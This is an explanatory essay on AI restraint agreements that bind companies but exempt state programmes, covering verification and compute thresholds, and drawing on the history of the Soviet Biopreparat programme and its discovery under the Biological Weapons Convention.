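# Covert state AI programmes and restraint agreements that bind only commercial companies

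## What does it mean for an AI limit to bind companies but not the state?

A restraint commitment is a promise, law or agreement to slow, cap or halt some kind of AI development. Most existing and proposed commitments apply to commercial developers, since private companies build the strongest models. A commitment that covers companies but not the state's own agencies is a company-only limit. Under such a limit, a government could hold its companies to a cap while its armed forces or intelligence services exceeded it, openly or in secret, and a rival government would have to judge how likely that was.

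Suppose the United States and China agree that each will order its commercial developers to stop training models with more than a set amount of computation, say 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in total. Both governments issue the order and the companies obey. Neither order mentions defence ministries or intelligence agencies.

Under this agreement, each government can still lawfully do almost everything it could do before. Its army can build a data centre and train a model ten times over the cap. Its intelligence service can rent the chips and hire the engineers that companies no longer need for training. Either body can further train a model that a company finished before the cap, or use any model for any military purpose, and neither has to tell anyone. Domestic law on budgets and procurement still applies, but the other government has no standing to invoke it.

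The wording doesn't settle whether a company may train a model above the cap for a military customer. An order that applies to developers would forbid it, but if the order applies only to commercial activity, a defence contract might exempt the work. The difference would matter a great deal to a ministry that has no laboratory of its own.

Voluntary limits on companies also leave the state unbound. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that AI laboratories each adopt "common limits". As Kaplan (2026) describes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. No ministry would be a party to that commitment. Other proposals do involve governments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,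 wants democratic governments to help govern the pace and the United States to coordinate with China. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 laboratory employees, asks Washington to support an international effort. But a government can help set a pace for industry without accepting that pace for itself.

### Four situations that are easy to confuse

An exempt programme is a state project that a limit does not cover, so running it breaks no rule. A covert programme is a state project whose existence or true purpose the state hides. A programme can be exempt, covert or both.

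A third term, verification, means the methods by which one party checks whether another is keeping its commitments. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such methods typically work by detecting violations. State programmes exempt from a company-only limit do not violate it, so even perfect verification of the limit would reveal nothing about them.

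Suppose China's defence ministry announces that it is training a model above the cap. This is an open exempt programme. Everybody knows it exists, though perhaps not what it can do. It breaks no rule, so Washington cannot allege a breach, but it can protest, start its own programme, ask for new terms, or leave the agreement if the terms allow it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines an extreme version, in which the US government brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) into one project under its direct control. By monopolising the chips, such a project might in effect ban frontier training everywhere else in the country. China would hardly see a ban on companies that came about in this way as restraint.

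If the ministry keeps its exempt programme secret, it still breaks no rule, because the agreement never required disclosure. The people who could know about the programme are its staff, the officials who fund it, some suppliers, and any foreign intelligence service that has found it. Treaty inspectors would be little help because they have no mandate to visit the ministry's sites. The rules for such work may also be secret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence and national security out of its survey, noting that governments often regulate AI in those areas through unpublished instruments, so an outsider cannot tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. Until the other side finds the programme, it sets its own policy on a false picture of what the state is doing. If it does find the programme, it can complain of bad faith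 and start a similar one, but it cannot claim that the agreement was breached. It is unclear how likely states are to run such programmes, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the size of the risk from secret AI projects among its open research questions.

The exemption also makes it harder to catch companies that cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two tasks: checking that the computing a party has reported (declared) under an agreement is compliant, and checking that the party has no undeclared large-scale computing. Under a company-only limit, ministries have no duty to declare anything, so an undeclared data centre is not proof of a breach. It might belong to a company that is cheating or to a ministry that is doing nothing unlawful, and in either case the host government can say it belongs to a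 ministry.

If the commitment binds the state itself, the same hidden data centre is a secret programme that breaches it. In a well-known example from another field, the Soviet organisation Biopreparat developed biological weapons while the Soviet Union was a party to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. Insiders and spies could know about such a breach, and so could inspectors if the agreement provides for them. Inspectors would need some form of managed access, meaning rules that let a host protect secrets on a sensitive site while showing that no banned work goes on there. A state is a hard opponent, and Scher and Thiergart design their methods on the assumption that attempts to cheat will come from well-resourced states.

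The injured side has many more options here. For a serious violation, Baker and colleagues list reciprocal non-compliance, sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees or of shared benefits from AI, and cyber or physical attack. For ambiguous evidence, they suggest escalating responses, starting with requests for clarification, then focused investigations and more intrusive checks, and finally temporary shutdowns of computing clusters and partial penalties. These are policy options, and an agreement's text would determine which of them it permits. They also burden both sides, so Baker and colleagues hope they would deter violations and never be used.

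The remaining case is a company that works secretly for the state while appearing to comply. This is civilian cover, the use of an ostensibly civilian body to hide military work, and Biopreparat was another example. Whether anyone has broken a rule depends on how the cap is worded, as discussed above. If it covers everything a company trains, the company is in breach, and so is its government if it promised to enforce the cap. If it excludes defence contracts, there may be deception but no breach. More people are in a position to notice the work than at a ministry's own site, because the company's staff, and often an outside cloud provider, handle it and auditors already visit the company.

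If a state commissioned a company's violation, the violation is hard to remedy because the state is also the authority that should punish the company. The other side must first show that the state commissioned the work. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this through reporting duties, because a host government can reasonably expect to discover a violation on its own territory before a foreign verifier does, and its failure to report one would point to complicity. That presumption is sensible, but failure to report doesn't prove complicity, since an incompetent regulator would look much the same as a complicit one. A government that feared exposure could also report its own contractor and deny having commissioned the work.

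### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes chips, electricity, skilled staff and data, and each stage uses these inputs differently. First, staff collect and clean a vast set of examples, many of them from the internet. In pre-training, thousands of chips then run for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, until it predicts text well. Post-training makes the model useful, for instance by rewarding it for solving science problems or writing working code. The finished model then runs on chips to answer questions or carry out tasks, which engineers call inference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training generally needs large amounts of compute and data, whereas data curation and some kinds of later tuning rely heavily on human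 labour.

Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which expresses any stock of AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research organisation that tracks the industry, makes the conversion like this:

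H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is the yardstick because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The unit is based on chips' specifications on paper, and real performance can differ.

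Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and about 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. The smallest of the five leading developers it covers, SpaceXAI, had about 615,000.

A single training run can be far smaller than that. According to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the cap in the opening case, is ten thousand times larger and so needs about 160,000 chip-weeks. If a bigger cluster works as efficiently as a small one, 10,000 H100s would finish in sixteen weeks. That many chips draw about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), and amount to less than one per cent of what OpenAI was using.

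A state programme is harder than this suggests, because the final training run is only part of the cost. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other research. An agency starting from nothing would have to pay for years of that work or obtain the results from someone who had. Starting from a company's finished weights would let an agency skip most of it, so the draft treaty also caps further training of existing models at 10²³ operations.

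Proposals for limits concentrate on chips because the other inputs are harder to track. Electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up almost no space, as Baker and colleagues point out. Chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Large clusters of chips also give off heat. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centres above roughly 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones, though they base the figure on a single open study. Staff matter too, because they could disclose the work.

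OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, which could rent the same machines to a ministry, so an observer can't tell from the hardware alone whether a cluster is civilian or military. The leading laboratories together probably account for under half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A cap on those laboratories would therefore leave most of the world's AI chips under the control of others, and the state could be one of their customers.

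Training compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. The draft treaty uses it as an available proxy for capability, which its drafters would prefer to limit directly. Koopmanschap and Barten found that proposals for strict limits ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The cap in the opening case would not have stopped those models. As methods improve, any fixed cap permits stronger models, and a state programme needs fewer chips to reach a given strength.

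### Limits on development and limits on military use

A cap on training size limits development, or what a party may build. A limit on military use governs what a party may do with a model, for example by forbidding an army to let AI choose targets without a person's approval. An agreement can include one without the other. In the opening case, an army could plan air strikes with a model that a company finished before the cap, and nobody would have broken the agreement. Under an agreement that only banned AI control of nuclear weapons, the same army could train a model of any size.

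Large-scale AI development and narrow military applications also call for different checks. Large-scale development occupies thousands of chips for months, and Baker and colleagues design their verification methods for activity of that size. They list restrictions on frontier models specialised for military purposes among the rules a verifier could check, perhaps through limits on weapons data in training, but they warn that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), however, hypothesises that growth in compute tracks specific risks more closely in military applications than in AI generally, and calls for shared infrastructure to monitor compute in military development. This may be true of general-purpose models that plan operations or break into networks, but it is much less plausible for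 a small program that steers a drone. The proposal also still depends on research to confirm the link.

The purpose of a training run is harder to see. Pre-training for a commercial chatbot and for an intelligence service can be the same process on the same chips. A military purpose tends to show up later, in the tuning data and in use, where the work can be smaller and easier to hide. During pre-training, an exempt run may therefore differ from a forbidden one only in its owner or customer. A cap on all large runs, whoever owned them, would remove the need to determine purpose at that stage, but it would not cover small military models.

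## How did the Soviet Union run Biopreparat while bound by a ban?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) prohibits work based on its purpose, which is as hard to see in microbiology as in an AI training run. The same culture can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. The Soviet Union negotiated the treaty's final text with the United States, signed it in 1972, and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme any country has run. Much of that programme was housed in Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation.

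### What the treaty forbids

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each party agrees "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for disease prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use such agents in war. The U.S. Department of State publishes the official text.

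Article I contains no list of banned organisms, so the ban covers even an organism that nobody had imagined in 1972 as soon as somebody makes it for a weapon. The drawback is that possession alone rarely proves a breach. A laboratory that develops a vaccine needs the live organism, and an outsider who found it there would still have to ask what it was for and why the laboratory held so much. Article I also does not mention research, so a government could argue that work short of development was allowed.

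Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) binds the state itself, including its armed forces. Article IV extends the ban to everyone else by requiring each party to take whatever measures are necessary to prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. Unlike a limit that binds only companies, the BWC exempted no ministry, and it covered Biopreparat whether the organisation is regarded as part of the state or as an enterprise on Soviet soil. But Article IV left enforcement to each government, and the Soviet government was running the programme it had a duty to prevent.

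A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the United Nations Security Council under Article VI. The complaint should include all possible evidence, but the treaty gives the complainant no means of collecting it. All parties must cooperate with any investigation that the Council opens. But the Soviet Union had a veto as a permanent member of the Council, and according to Sims (2001), in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*, anyone bringing a complaint knew that a permanent member could block it from the start. Neutral and non-aligned states, led on this point by Alva Myrdal of Sweden, had wanted a fact-finding stage that no veto could stop, but the sponsors of such amendments withdrew them all in 1971. No state had used Article VI when Sims wrote. Russia invoked it in October 2022 against Ukraine and the United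 States (CBW Magazine, 2022).

### Why there were no inspections

In July 1969, Britain proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons. Moscow objected that chemical and biological weapons belonged in one agreement. That November, President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up its own biological weapons, a step that Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, calls highly unusual and unanticipated. Moscow dropped its objection to a separate treaty on 30 March 1971, and American and Soviet negotiators spent the next few months rewriting the British draft between themselves.

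According to Sims, they removed from it the explicit ban on using the weapons, the limits on research, and a role for the UN Secretary-General in investigating some alleged breaches. In slides for CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, Milton Leitenberg says more broadly that the two governments deleted verification. When they presented identical drafts on 5 August 1971, no other Western state would at first co-sponsor the American one. France later abstained in the General Assembly, partly because it thought the international controls inadequate.

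Sims attributes the omission to haste, because Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to finish the treaty quickly so that they could complete a nuclear arms agreement with Moscow, which they did in May 1972. Suresh (2025), in *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention*, puts more weight on mutual suspicion. Soviet officials feared that inspectors would be spies, and American officials feared that a hidden Soviet programme would escape detection.

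The US government also thought it was giving up very little. In his December 1974 *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Fred Iklé conceded to the Senate that compliance would be difficult to verify in relatively closed societies, especially with the ban on development. He recommended ratification anyway. He argued that biological weapons had doubtful military value, so the United States was losing no useful option and verification mattered less. His other reasons were that the weapons were morally repugnant and that wide membership of the treaty might discourage a secret competition. He added that nobody should treat the BWC's weak verification as a precedent for other arms agreements.

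Iklé was asking senators to approve a treaty, so he had reason to play down its faults. Still, his testimony is the best evidence of how Washington reasoned at the time. That reasoning was flawed because it was based on what the weapons were worth to the United States, which had already destroyed its stockpile, and took little account of the possibility that Moscow might value them more highly. A Soviet agency had ordered the creation of Biopreparat eight months before he testified.

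### The second generation

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did not prevent this because it banned only their use, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked for Biopreparat, recalled that by the late 1960s the programme had achieved so little that commanders considered closing it. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons were far more important. Soviet biology was also recovering after Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics and imposed the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko.

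The fullest account of what happened next comes from a 900-page history that Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published in 2012, and from a shorter study of the decision, Zilinskas (2016), *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Zilinskas attributes the decision mainly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist and loyal party member, became one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He argued that the new techniques of genetic engineering could produce better weapons and that the Americans would probably try to make them. Yefim Smirnov, a general and military doctor, headed the 7th Directorate of the General Staff, which ran the existing programme. That programme was stagnating, and he had an interest in defending it.

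According to Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who later defected, Ovchinnikov made the case in a memorandum to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971. It called for a long, expensive commitment modelled on the Soviet nuclear programme. Pasechnik never read the memorandum himself but heard about it from friends at the Academy of Sciences. In the CISSM slides, Leitenberg dates it to 1971 and names four scientists behind it, including Ovchinnikov.

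It is less clear when the decision was made and who made it. Zilinskas dates it to between 1969 and 1971, though he also calls it "the 1972 decision". In one passage he infers that the Politburo delegated the matter to the Defence Ministry and the General Staff because Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, disliked military questions. But elsewhere he writes that the Politburo decided. Perhaps the Politburo approved a plan that the General Staff had already settled, but nobody outside Russia has seen the papers.

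The steps that followed are a little clearer:

- In 1971 a top-secret edict gave priority to modern biotechnology for military purposes and ordered the establishment of Biopreparat, according to Zilinskas.
- In 1972 the Council of Ministers set up an interagency council on molecular biology and genetics. The Defence Ministry sat on it beside the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture, according to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists.
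- In 1973, FAS adds, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued a decree creating Biopreparat to carry out the council's programme.
- On 24 April 1974 the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry, a civilian agency known as Glavmikrobioprom, issued the order that formally created the organisation. In June Biopreparat took over several existing plants.

Also in 1974, the government issued a public edict promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The edict started a real civilian programme and would have given anyone who noticed the new laboratories an innocent explanation for them.

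This sequence probably explains why writers disagree about when Biopreparat began, since they seem to be dating it from different documents. Chas Bartolome (2022), in *Biopreparat*, dates it to 1971, FAS to 1973, and Rimmington (2022), in *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction*, to 1974.

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972, but the treaty entered into force on 26 March 1975, so Biopreparat is slightly older than the binding ban. Zilinskas describes the Soviet Union as already violating the treaty's main provisions when it signed. Carus's review *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2014) dates the violation from 1975, which is correct under the treaty's terms. The Soviet Union could have shut the programme down before the treaty took effect, and Article II allowed nine more months after that to destroy stocks or convert them to peaceful uses. Instead, the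 Soviet Union ratified the treaty and declared that it possessed no biological weapons.

### Who was in charge

The Military Industrial Commission (VPK in Russian) oversaw every Soviet weapon from factory construction to finished product. Zilinskas thinks it had no part in the original decision, because the new biotechnologies were largely unknown to the bodies that usually shaped such choices. He and Leitenberg judge that the VPK was crucial to keeping the programme going once it was under way.

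The General Staff gave military direction through its 15th Directorate, a small group that replaced the 7th Directorate when the new programme began. Smirnov led the directorate until he retired in 1985. Biopreparat formally answered to Glavmikrobioprom, the civilian agency whose name was on the founding order, but its money came from the Defence Ministry and its head was a lieutenant general, according to FAS. Zilinskas writes that Biopreparat in fact reported to the 15th Directorate.

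Biopreparat was only one part of the Soviet effort, though writers sometimes use the name for the whole. The Defence Ministry kept its own institutes, most of them much older, when Biopreparat was set up. The 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, for example, began at a Defence Ministry site. The Ministry of Agriculture ran a separate programme, code-named Ekology, aimed at crops and livestock. Leitenberg's slides set out the parts roughly as follows.

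| Body | Outward status | Main sites |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Ministry | Military | Institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk; a medical academy in Leningrad, probably for defensive work only; an island test site in the Aral Sea |
| Biopreparat | Civilian | Institutes at Obolensk, Koltsovo, Leningrad and Lyubuchany; a production base at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan; about 40 other facilities |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Civilian | Five institutes in Russia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, with reserve production plants |
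| Ministry of Health | Civilian | The anti-plague system, and a directorate with a contributing research programme |

Counts of Biopreparat's sites are fairly consistent. Leitenberg's list has about 45, and FAS's *Biopreparat* gives about 40, including a dozen major complexes. Many of the others were ordinary production units or reserve plants, not weapons laboratories.

Estimates of staff numbers vary more, partly because they cover different groups. Rimmington puts Biopreparat at more than 30,000 people at its height, and other estimates run to 40,000. A higher figure, 65,000, covers scientists, engineers and support staff across the entire Soviet programme, according to a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. Together, these estimates suggest that about half of the programme's staff, or somewhat more, worked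 for Biopreparat, the part that looked civilian.

### A cover that was partly true

The Soviet Union had a large, legitimate microbiological industry that made medicines, food supplements and protein grown from microbes, so a new organisation with fermenters, cold stores and microbiologists did not stand out. Zilinskas counts the industry's existence among the conditions that made the programme possible.

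Some of the plants had been dual-purpose from the beginning. Work on a chemical factory at Berdsk, near Novosibirsk, began in 1957, and a government decree of 1958 led to another at Omutninsk. Both made civilian goods, and planners intended them to switch to biological agents in a war. Biopreparat acquired both in 1974. A treaty that depends on purpose is hard to apply to such reserve plants, because in peacetime their products are lawful, their equipment is much like any other factory's, and the evidence of intent is in mobilisation plans that no outsider will see.

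Biopreparat's civilian role grew over time. By the late 1980s it controlled the domestic production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines, and its managers were dealing with Western drug companies, so an official who called it a pharmaceutical concern was telling part of the truth.

It is uncertain how much of Biopreparat's work was civilian. Leitenberg puts the share at about 15 per cent and says the institutes did this work as cover. FAS says the staff were split roughly evenly between new weapons and "cures and antidotes". The two figures may be compatible, since work on antidotes can also be military if they protect an army that plans to use the weapon, and FAS appears to be describing the whole network. Neither figure comes with a published breakdown, so I would not rely on either.

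The institutes hid their work behind two cover stories, which the staff called legends. The open legend, for local residents and most employees, was that the institute did civilian research. Trusted staff were told a closed legend, that the institute was secretly developing defences against biological attack. Only people with a special "F clearance" officially knew that the work was offensive. At the virology institute in Koltsovo, later called Vector, 30 of 4,200 employees had that clearance, according to Leitenberg's slides.

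Both legends described work permitted by Article I, which allows biological agents for peaceful and protective purposes. Someone who believed the closed legend could handle dangerous organisms at a guarded site and think the work was lawful. A defector who knew only that legend could have described the laboratory accurately without proving a breach.

The evidence on how many people believed the legends is mixed. Former Biopreparat scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that nobody had told them about the BWC. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the treaty had entered into force but did not print Article I or Article II. Scientists at the Defence Ministry's institutes did know of the treaty, and their superiors told them that the Americans were cheating. Domaradskij scoffed at the idea that a colleague could have failed to understand what the work was for. Former weapons scientists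 have a reason to plead ignorance, and many of those without clearance probably guessed the work's purpose.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, kept two departments in each institute to control documents and communications. The institutes used post office box numbers as addresses, and Central Committee papers referred to biological weapons as "special problems". Leitenberg concludes that by 1990 only four people knew everything about the programme: the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, the defence minister, the head of the KGB, and the Central Committee secretary for the defence industry. He presumes that the VPK knew as well. Even the memorandum written to brief Gorbachev that year contained some false information.

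Soviet diplomats who denied the programme may therefore have believed what they were saying, but at least one knew the denials were false. When Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, delivered a draft reply to Western accusations in 1990, deputy foreign minister Victor Karpov said he knew none of it was true.

### Why Moscow did it

The scientists' motive is the best documented. Ovchinnikov wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West, and weapons were the way to get it funded. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may be apocryphal. He also reports that nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential figure in winning support, and several said that the weapons did not interest him.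 Carus interprets the history the same way. However, these witnesses were mostly scientists, who would have known their own side of the bargain best.

Zilinskas has to infer the General Staff's reasons for funding biological weapons from what is known about its thinking on other weapons. Soviet planners in the early 1970s believed that the United States was ahead in the nuclear competition, and they habitually copied American technology. The Soviet Union had also fought border clashes with China in 1969, and planners worried about the size of China's population. A secret weapon that rivals could not prepare for might offset some of these disadvantages. Some planners also believed, or said they believed, that the American biological weapons programme had continued in secret.

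The treaty may have made the programme more attractive. Leitenberg argues that once the Americans had stopped, Moscow saw a chance to gain an advantage that nobody would match. Zilinskas lists the high probability of keeping the programme secret among the six factors behind the decision. He notes that a hidden weapon deters nobody, but after signing the BWC Moscow could not have admitted to having one anyway. The programme also fitted Brezhnev's approach to détente, the easing of relations with Washington. In 1971 he reportedly told the Politburo that communists would "string along with the capitalists for a while" and continue their military programmes.

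There is little evidence that all this amounted to a strategy. According to Leitenberg, the Defence Ministry was not enthusiastic about the decision and partly carried on with its older methods. Everything it produced and stockpiled came from the first generation of work, and the results of the second were ready only by 1990, when the Soviet state was close to collapse. He suggests this may have been a procurement programme "run amok", with huge research and production capacity but weak plans for using the results. Carus is more cautious. The 2012 history could describe only two delivery devices, but he finds it hard to believe that so large a programme produced so little of military use. Other weapons may have existed in places to which historians have no access.

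### What the archives still hide

Zilinskas writes that all contemporary documents on the offensive programme remain classified, and that none of the officers and officials who ran it has discussed it except to deny that it existed or was offensive. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, tried to obtain a secret 1967 decree on chemical and biological preparations but found only its entry in an index. Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the programme, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

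Leitenberg and Zilinskas worked around this by interviewing about a dozen scientists from the programme and dozens of other people. They also used some Central Committee papers and declassified British and American documents, according to CISSM's description of their book. Rimmington found official documents on Biopreparat in Russian state archives. Nearly all of these sources cover the ostensibly civilian side. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to keep track of decisions at the top, and much of what they knew about military planning came from remarks that military colleagues let slip.

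Historians can describe Biopreparat's institutes in detail but cannot say whom the weapons were meant for. Former scientists often named China, but they were guessing. Leitenberg does not know whether the Central Committee ever discussed plans for using the weapons, or what the Defence Ministry's three main institutes have done since 1992. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. The Russian government has since withdrawn the admission and officially maintains that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

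## How did outsiders find Biopreparat, and why did it take so long?

Western governments had long suspected the Soviet Union of developing biological weapons, but they had no detailed account of Biopreparat until one of its institute directors defected in late October 1989. The defection came about eighteen years after the secret edict of 1971, fifteen and a half years after the order of 24 April 1974 that created the organisation, and fourteen years and seven months after the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) entered into force.

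### Suspicion without proof

Some of the earliest leads came from captured Soviet soldiers, whom German intelligence officers questioned about their country's germ weapons during the Second World War. The United States obtained the results after 1945. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) recounts that German files identified Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea, as a test site. Overhead photographs from 1957 showed towers, a few buildings and the security of a military base. Yet American analysts who reviewed the evidence in 1965 declined to call it a biological test site, because its test grids looked small and ill-defined, it had no sophisticated airstrip, and it did not resemble the American proving grounds. In 1986, fifty years after the Soviet test range there first became fully operational, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service,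 still listed the island only as a "candidate".

The CIA made a similar mistake about intentions. In 1969 it judged that Soviet commanders were sceptical of biological weapons and that political considerations would weigh heavily against using them first. Nixon had this analysis when he gave up the American programme. Smithson calls the analysis far off the mark, but it was a fair description of 1969, when Soviet commanders were thinking of closing their own stagnant programme. It was out of date within about two years, and the CIA had no source who could have reported the change.

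In the 1970s, while Biopreparat was taking over plants and building institutes, American intelligence on the subject was "meager and often of dubious value", according to the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas that FAS summarises.

### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Foreigners could not enter the city without permission, and the news took six months to get out. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report in October. That month the CIA summarised an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths and concluded that it had too little evidence to attribute them to a weapon.

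More detail emerged early in 1980, including the claim that spores had escaped from a military site. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military base called Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. The satellites had recorded all this at the time, but analysts didn't see its importance until émigrés told them where to look.

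Better evidence came in March 1980, when the DIA compiled reports from four informants. The most useful was a physician who had talked to colleagues treating the victims, whose symptoms did not fit anthrax caught from food or through a cut in the skin. By then the American agencies believed that an accident at Compound 19 had released a cloud of spores, but they could not prove it because their case depended on second-hand testimony and the behaviour of Soviet troops.

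Moscow blamed tainted meat, which was a good cover story because anthrax was endemic in the region and Soviet vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. Tass, the state news agency, accused Washington of inventing the affair to speed up the arms race.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He was not persuaded. American analysts thought that inhaled anthrax killed quickly. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, so the analysts supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from contaminated cattle. But there was no sign of intestinal anthrax, which infected meat causes, and Meselson took this as a reason to distrust the informants. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk that April had also noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists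 to present their contaminated-meat explanation in the United States, and he called it "completely plausible". The following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

The dispute ended only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Russian doctors showed the team autopsy slides of tissue from between the victims' lungs, which had the damage that inhaled anthrax causes. Researchers also rediscovered experiments from the 1950s in which inhaled spores took weeks to cause illness, so inhalation could also explain the late deaths. The team then mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military site to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. Meselson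 published these results in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) and accepted that the spores had come from the military site.

The intelligence agencies were right about the accident, and Meselson was right that their account did not fully explain the later deaths. They still disagreed about how much anthrax was released. Meselson estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, which could have come from defensive research that the treaty allows. Veterans of the American weapons programme thought his estimate absurd and argued that pounds had escaped. The DIA had put the amount at 10 kilograms in 1986, and Smithson gives about 100 grams. The amount alone may never settle whether the work was lawful. People in the programme gave stronger evidence on this point, saying that the site was producing anthrax on an industrial scale and that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

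Even a quick answer would not have exposed Biopreparat, because Compound 19 belonged to the Defence Ministry. The accident made Biopreparat more important, because Moscow moved the lost production to a plant that Biopreparat ran at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

### Ten years of accusations

American officials raised Sverdlovsk with Moscow six or seven times under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to Leitenberg's slides for CISSM. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the BWC and destroying détente. In January 1984 the Reagan administration formally reported to Congress that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty.

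By then, American intelligence knew about part of the programme. It had identified at least seven military facilities and the interagency council that supervised the work. It also inferred from Soviet scientific papers and heavy spending on biotechnology that Soviet scientists were trying to engineer new pathogens. All of this was correct, and Wampler and Blanton observe that the accusations of the 1980s understated the problem.

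Few outsiders believed them, partly because Washington had damaged its own credibility. It had also accused Soviet allies of attacking people in South-East Asia with a fungal poison known as "yellow rain", and investigators, including Meselson, found no good support for the charge. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, later said that the biological estimates "went beyond the evidence too many times".

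Better satellites would not have helped much. An analyst could pick out the bunkers at Stepnogorsk, but the other buildings gave no outward sign of the anthrax factory inside. The equipment did not reveal the factory's purpose either, because civilian plants used the same kinds. The Defense Intelligence Agency conceded that peaceful and military disease research were "virtually indistinguishable", since a public health laboratory also needs to know how infectious a microbe is and how it behaves in the air. Critics whose appeal appeared beside Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* proposed that the two countries open their declared biological defence laboratories to each other's scientists. The proposal was sensible but unlikely to expose a secret programme, which could be kept out of the declared laboratories.

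### Pasechnik's defection

Vladimir Pasechnik directed Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, one of its main research centres. He defected to Britain in October 1989. British officials questioned him for several months and shared the results with Washington. He told them about a large network of institutes behind a civilian front and about work on genetically engineered pathogens.

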